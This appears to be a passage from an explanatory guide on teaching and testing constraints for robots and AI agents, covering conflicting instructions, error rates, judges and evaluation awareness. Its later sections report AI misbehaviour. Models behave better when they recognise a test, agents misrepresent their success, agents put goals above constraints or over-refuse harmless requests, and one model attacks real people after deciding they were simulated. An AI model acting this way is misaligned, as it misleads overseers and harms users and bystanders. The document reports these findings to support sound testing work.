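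Twelve people taught a real robot arm in three conditions, in which the robot named the feature they had neglected, acted out what it had learned so far, or just asked for more demonstrations. When the robot named the feature, people overwhelmingly said they had concentrated on it. When they watched the robot's behaviour, they often misjudged what was wrong. Watching a trial run is therefore not a reliable substitute for being told in words which feature was neglected.

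The effect on learning was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.016 to 0.018 in the other conditions. The gain depended on giving the new demonstrations extra weight for the named feature; without it, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. Workload did not differ significantly. Five participants preferred the explanation, five the trial run and two neither. The robot's explanation was always correct in this study, but a robot that confidently named the wrong feature could mislead people.

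Questions can also help people check what a robot has understood. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian and colleagues (2022) note that the questions that give a robot the most information can seem arbitrary or misleading to the person answering, so they propose choosing questions that also reveal what the robot has learned. A robot that offers a choice between two ways round the laptop, for instance, also shows that it has understood the laptop is off limits.

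### When the channels conflict

Suppose the user has told the robot "not over the laptop", then later carries a full glass over it. The user may have slipped, made an exception, changed their mind, or never meant the rule so strictly. If the robot treats the rule as certain and the user as faultless, every hypothesis in the table now has a probability of zero and the calculation cannot be completed.

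The robot can avoid this by allowing for mistakes. Suppose a user says "not over the laptop" with probability 0.95 if they mind that route and 0.05 if they don't, and that a user who minds it still takes it on 2% of trips. After the three inputs, the chance that nothing is forbidden is then about 1% instead of zero. One trip over the laptop raises it to 31%, and a second raises it to 94%. Two careless trips could therefore overturn a rule that protects the laptop, so the robot should ask the user after the first. This argument is reasoned rather than tested, and the percentages depend heavily on the assumed rate of slips.

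Language models can also stop following an instruction and start following a pattern after repeated examples that contradict the instruction, according to work by Camassa and Shiller summarised in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026). Scores on standard capability tests poorly predicted which models would do this. Anyone who teaches a house style with a rule and a folder of old documents should therefore remove the documents that break the rule.

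Written instructions can also conflict with each other. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed conflicting instructions in realistic surrounding text, and models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. This helps when a user has changed their mind, but it also means a passing remark can override a standing rule. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since requests in the Harness-IF experiment had no advantage over project files even though the requests came later.

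Models seem especially likely to break a standing rule when the current request conflicts with it. *IHEval* (2025) tested whether models kept to formatting rules set by a system message. Their score fell from 79.6 to 59.5 when earlier parts of the conversation conflicted with the rules, and to 17.7 when the current request did. Newer models may do better, but if a constraint must hold despite such requests, it is safer to enforce it with a check or an access restriction than with text alone.

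When inputs conflict and the user couldn't undo a mistake, the system should keep the stricter constraint and ask. If the user could undo it, the system can follow the more recent and specific input and say which rule it has set aside. A push on the robot's arm needs different treatment, because the user may have a reason that the robot can't see. For example, someone might push the arm over a laptop to get the arm away from a child. The robot should give way at once, but should not conclude that it may carry drinks over the laptop from then on.

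## Testing whether a constraint was learned

A system can read a constraint back correctly and still break it, so the user also has to test what it does. One way to do this has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as a breach and how to record the system's actions.
2. Build cases where the constraint applies, harmless near-misses where it does not, cases where keeping it is costly, and cases late in a long task.
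3. Run each case several times, with the same software the system will use at work.
4. Calculate the miss rate and the overgeneralisation rate separately.
5. Look for the cause of each failure before changing how the constraint is conveyed.

### Scoring the actions and the result

A test should measure compliance from the record of the agent's actions and completion from the result. Finishing the task should not offset a breach, a principle that Huang and colleagues also follow. Some evaluations combine the two measures. *GroundEval* (2026) multiplies a run's combined score by (1 − v)², where v is its rate of violations. An agent that does perfect work but has a violation rate of 50% gets 0.25, and an agent that keeps every rule but does poor work could get the same score. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports compliance alone, as a weighted share of the constraints kept, but the tester has to choose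 the weights, which strongly affect the score.

Benchmarks also disagree about what counts as a breach. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a travel agent that holds two tickets for the same leg has broken the rule even if it later cancels one, but an invalid request that the software rejects without effect does not count. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) likewise counts only forbidden actions that took effect. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed boundaries under pressure to reach a goal, counts a forbidden call even if it returns an error. Counting attempts makes more sense when testing whether a system has learned a constraint, because an agent that keeps trying to make untested commits has not learned the rule, even if a check blocks them.

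A run is informative only if it reaches the point where the constraint applies. An agent that gives up before committing anything has not broken "tests before commit", but it has not shown that it would follow the rule. The judge used by Zhu and colleagues passes such runs. *RF-Agent* (2026), a study of an agent that searches for radio signals, instead counts violations of each obligation only in episodes where the agent was required and able to meet it. In one set of tests, the agent stopped too early in 13 of the 36 episodes that required it to continue after a detection, a miss rate of 36%. Averaging over all episodes would have lowered that rate.

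### Building the cases

| Kind of case | Open drinks and electronics | Tests before commit |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint applies | The shortest route for an open glass passes over a games console | The agent has edited the code and the task ends with a commit |
| Near-miss | A sealed bottle could take the same route | The tests have already passed since the last edit |
| Costly to keep | The only other route for the glass is twice as long | The tests take an hour and the user is in a hurry |
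| Late in a long task | The glass is the thirtieth item the robot has carried that evening | The software has summarised the conversation since the user stated the rule |

The drink cases use the console because a robot taught with a laptop might have learned to avoid only that laptop. The bottle takes the same route as the glass so that only one thing changes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to language models. It pairs questions about the same tool in two situations, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A model that knows what a humidifier does but ignores the state of the room will get one of the two wrong.

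A short test cannot show what happens late in a long task. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents, and recommends tests that match the length of real work. It also turned the failures it observed into tests, and found that models that improved on these tests behaved more safely in production. A user can do this on a small scale by turning each correction into a test case.

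Running the cases without the constraint also helps, as in the Harness-IF experiment, because compliance may only reflect habit. If the robot can't deliver a sealed bottle even without the constraint, it fails because it lacks the skill, not because it overgeneralised.

### Over-refusal tests as a precedent

Researchers have built large sets of near-misses to study over-refusal, in which a language model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about closing a program. Training a model to refuse more of the harmful requests often makes it refuse more of the harmless ones too.

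*XSTest* (2023) established the format for such tests, with 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It separates full refusals from partial ones. For the robot, these would correspond to refusing to carry the bottle and carrying it the long way round. One Mistral model fully refused two of the 250 safe requests. When the researchers added a protective system prompt, it fully refused 24 and partially refused another 23. The model is old, but the result shows that a written safeguard can cause overgeneralisation that a test with only harmful requests would miss.

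Later test sets made the near-misses more systematic. For *OR-Bench* (2024), a language model rewrote each harmful request into five safe ones that still looked alarming, without words such as "legal" that would reveal they were safe. *FalseReject* (2025) had a model screen candidates for ones that looked harmful at first but were benign. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) labels the words likely to trigger a refusal in each of its 580 requests, so a tester can see what caused a mistaken refusal. It also includes multi-turn conversations.

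Because these researchers looked for requests likely to provoke a refusal, the rates they found don't show how often models refuse harmless requests in everyday use. Results from near-misses that a user builds have the same limit. The researchers' sets also measure caution that models acquired in training, not a constraint that someone taught them.

### Calculating two error rates

The two rates have different denominators:

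miss rate = applicable cases where the system broke the constraint / all applicable cases

overgeneralisation rate = near-misses where the system held back / all near-misses.

Suppose a system breaks the constraint in 2 of 40 applicable cases and refuses 15 of 40 near-misses. Its miss rate is 5% and its overgeneralisation rate is 37.5%. Pooling the cases gives an accuracy of (38 + 25) / 80, or about 79%. A system with the opposite pattern has the same accuracy:

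| System | Miss rate | Overgeneralisation rate | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 37.5% | 79% |
| Careless | 37.5% | 5% | 79% |

The pooled figure also depends on the mix of cases. If 72 of the 80 cases were applicable, the cautious system would score about 92% without having changed. Dong and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. Two small models scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a benchmark on when to use a tool, but one rarely used it even when it should have, and the other used it in most cases.

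Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates a system's ability to tell cases apart from its readiness to hold back. Let H be the share of applicable cases in which the system holds back, and F the share of near-misses in which it does. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the cautious system, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.375) is −0.32, so d′ is 1.96 and c is −0.66. The careless system has the same d′ but a c of +0.66. The two can tell the cases apart equally well, but the cautious one is much readier to hold back.

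When a user rewrites a rule after a miss, it matters whether the model gets better at recognizing when the rule applies or only becomes readier to apply it. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. Clearer prompts made the models readier to refuse but did not reliably help them tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The clearest prompts also included a fallback for uncertain cases, such as refusing by default.

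The final version of the drink rule has a similar fallback, so the miss rate might fall after adding it only because the robot refuses more often. Rerunning the near-misses would show whether it does. The study is weaker evidence about a user's own constraints, because it concerned harmful requests in general, and about the three newest models, because they answered only 28 to 30 requests per condition.

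### How many clean runs are enough

Forty cases leave a lot of uncertainty. With 2 misses in 40, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 0.6% to 17%. With 15 needless refusals in 40, the interval for the needless refusal rate is about 23% to 54%.

A result of zero misses is also uncertain. If the true miss rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

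p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 runs, this gives 9.5%. A system that breaks the constraint in one run in ten would produce 30 clean runs about 4% of the time, and one that breaks it in one run in twenty would do so 21% of the time. The limit is approximately 3/n. The agent in *RF-Agent* never violated three other obligations, which were tested in 43, 88 and 169 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the upper limits are 6.7%, 3.3% and 1.8%.

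Serious failures can be rare enough that a short test misses them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs has a 55% chance of never appearing in 30 runs, and a tester would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

These limits apply only to the mix of cases tested. Thirty trips past the same laptop are little evidence of how the robot will behave near a console it doesn't recognise.

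Repeated runs of the same case answer a different question. If a system keeps the constraint with probability q in each run, then over k runs

chance of keeping it at least once = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

chance of keeping it every time = qᵏ.

If a system keeps a constraint with probability q = 0.95 in each of k = 10 independent runs, it is practically certain to keep it in at least one run but has only a 60% chance of keeping it in all ten. With q = 0.7, the chance of at least one success is still above 99.99%, but the chance of ten successes is only 3%. Success in at least one run shows that the system can keep the constraint, but a user who depends on the constraint needs success in every run.

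These formulas assume that all cases are equally difficult. If the system instead always fails on one case in twenty and never fails on the rest, its average compliance is still 95%, but it passes all ten runs on 95% of cases instead of 60%. Repeating each case therefore helps distinguish general unreliability from a specific gap, which is easier to fix. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't estimate how much results vary between repeated runs.

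### Who judges

A program can judge whether a test command came before a commit, but many constraints need a person or a language model to judge them. Zhu and colleagues compared their model judge with the majority verdict of five senior engineers on 480 checklist items. They agreed on 89.4%. Since judges sometimes agree by luck, researchers also use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

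Agreement (kappa) was 0.78 between the model and the engineers' majority and 0.83 among the engineers. The model did best on items that a simple rule could verify (0.86) and worst on difficult items about order and priority (0.69).

Most of the disagreements arose because the model was too lenient. In 41.2% of them, it tended to pass runs that met only part of a requirement. In 26.7%, it sometimes accepted steps in the wrong order, and in 19.4% it gave too much credit to agents that mentioned a constraint in their report without acting on it. The published compliance rates may therefore be somewhat too high. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes the opposite bias, in which longer records of an agent's work make model judges reject more correct work. It attributes this partly to excerpts that don't make clear which option they describe, and proposes labelling the excerpts.

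When breaches are rare, even a few false alarms can distort the result. Suppose a model breaks a constraint in 5% of runs, and a judge catches 90% of those breaches but also flags 5% of clean runs. The measured breach rate will be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9%. *ScopeBench* guards against careless verdicts by requiring the judge to cite the action and the clause it broke. The judge isn't told which model it is assessing, and it cannot overrule a program that has verified a violation. A judge can also miss breaches, which is why the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating rates from its own automated monitor as lower bounds.

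None of these figures measures agreement with the person who set the constraint. The engineers judged constraints they had not written, using explicit pass conditions. In a separate audit of 50 tasks, they rated 94% of the constraints as feasible, so some recorded failures may come from constraints that no agent could have met. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' simulated users, which predicted most real objections but misidentified the preference behind them about a third of the time.

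Before relying on a judge, the user should grade a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include cases that fall just outside the rule, because if the judge and the system both read the rule too broadly, the judge will approve the system's needless refusals.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Zhu and colleagues also had a language model assign a cause to 20,726 failures by 14 set-ups. The table gives their results, with a way to check each cause and a possible response. The checks and responses are based on reasoning, and the study did not test them.

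| Cause | Share of failures | How to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not perceived: no sign that the agent registered the constraint | 38.2% | Repeat the rule just before the relevant step | Reload the rule at that step, or add an executable check |
| Given lower priority: the agent understood it but put another goal first | 21.9% | Make the constraint cheap to keep and run the case again | State the priority in the rule, or block the action |
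| Partly kept: the agent missed a part or an edge case | 14.5% | See which part is missing | Correct that part, then split the rule into separate items |
| Misunderstood: the agent tried to comply but misread it | 13.3% | Ask how the rule applies to a near-miss | Reword the rule, or demonstrate a case on each side of its limit |
| Interference from the surrounding software | 6.9% | Check what text the model received | Fix the software before changing channel |
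| Beyond the agent's ability | 5.2% | Ask for the required action on its own | Demonstrate the action, or leave it to a person |

The language model inferred these causes from the wording of the constraint and the judge's explanation, so they are hypotheses. An agent that read a rule and silently ignored it would look the same as one that never noticed it. That may partly explain why Tang and colleagues attributed most constraint violations to a failure to follow clear instructions.

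The most common cause of violations also depends on the constraint. Agents most often violated workflow and testing constraints because they failed to perceive them, and limits on what they could change because they gave those limits lower priority. A reminder when the agent commits is therefore a sensible first response if it skips the tests, while an agent that keeps editing unrelated files may need the limit to be given higher priority or its access to be restricted.

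The 6.9% for interference probably understates the software's effect. GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5% of checklist items in a program called OpenCode and 30.8% in another called Cline. Different prompts and tools can affect whether a model detects a rule at all, so it is worth repeating the test after changing the software.

### When the system recognises the test

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system learned a constraint if it behaved well because it recognised the test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's published safety assessment, or system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed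 the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A tester also cannot rely on the model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very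 tentative.

Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a system look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective shifted its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect one shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. This is compatible with peralice's result, because the line added there also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

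A breach during a test is still evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

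More realistic tests can reduce the problem. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI used real conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave in deployment. A user can test a constraint during ordinary work by stating it where they normally would and not mentioning a test. If a breach would do real harm, the user can give the agent a copy of the files, or fill the robot's glass with water and put a broken console under its route.
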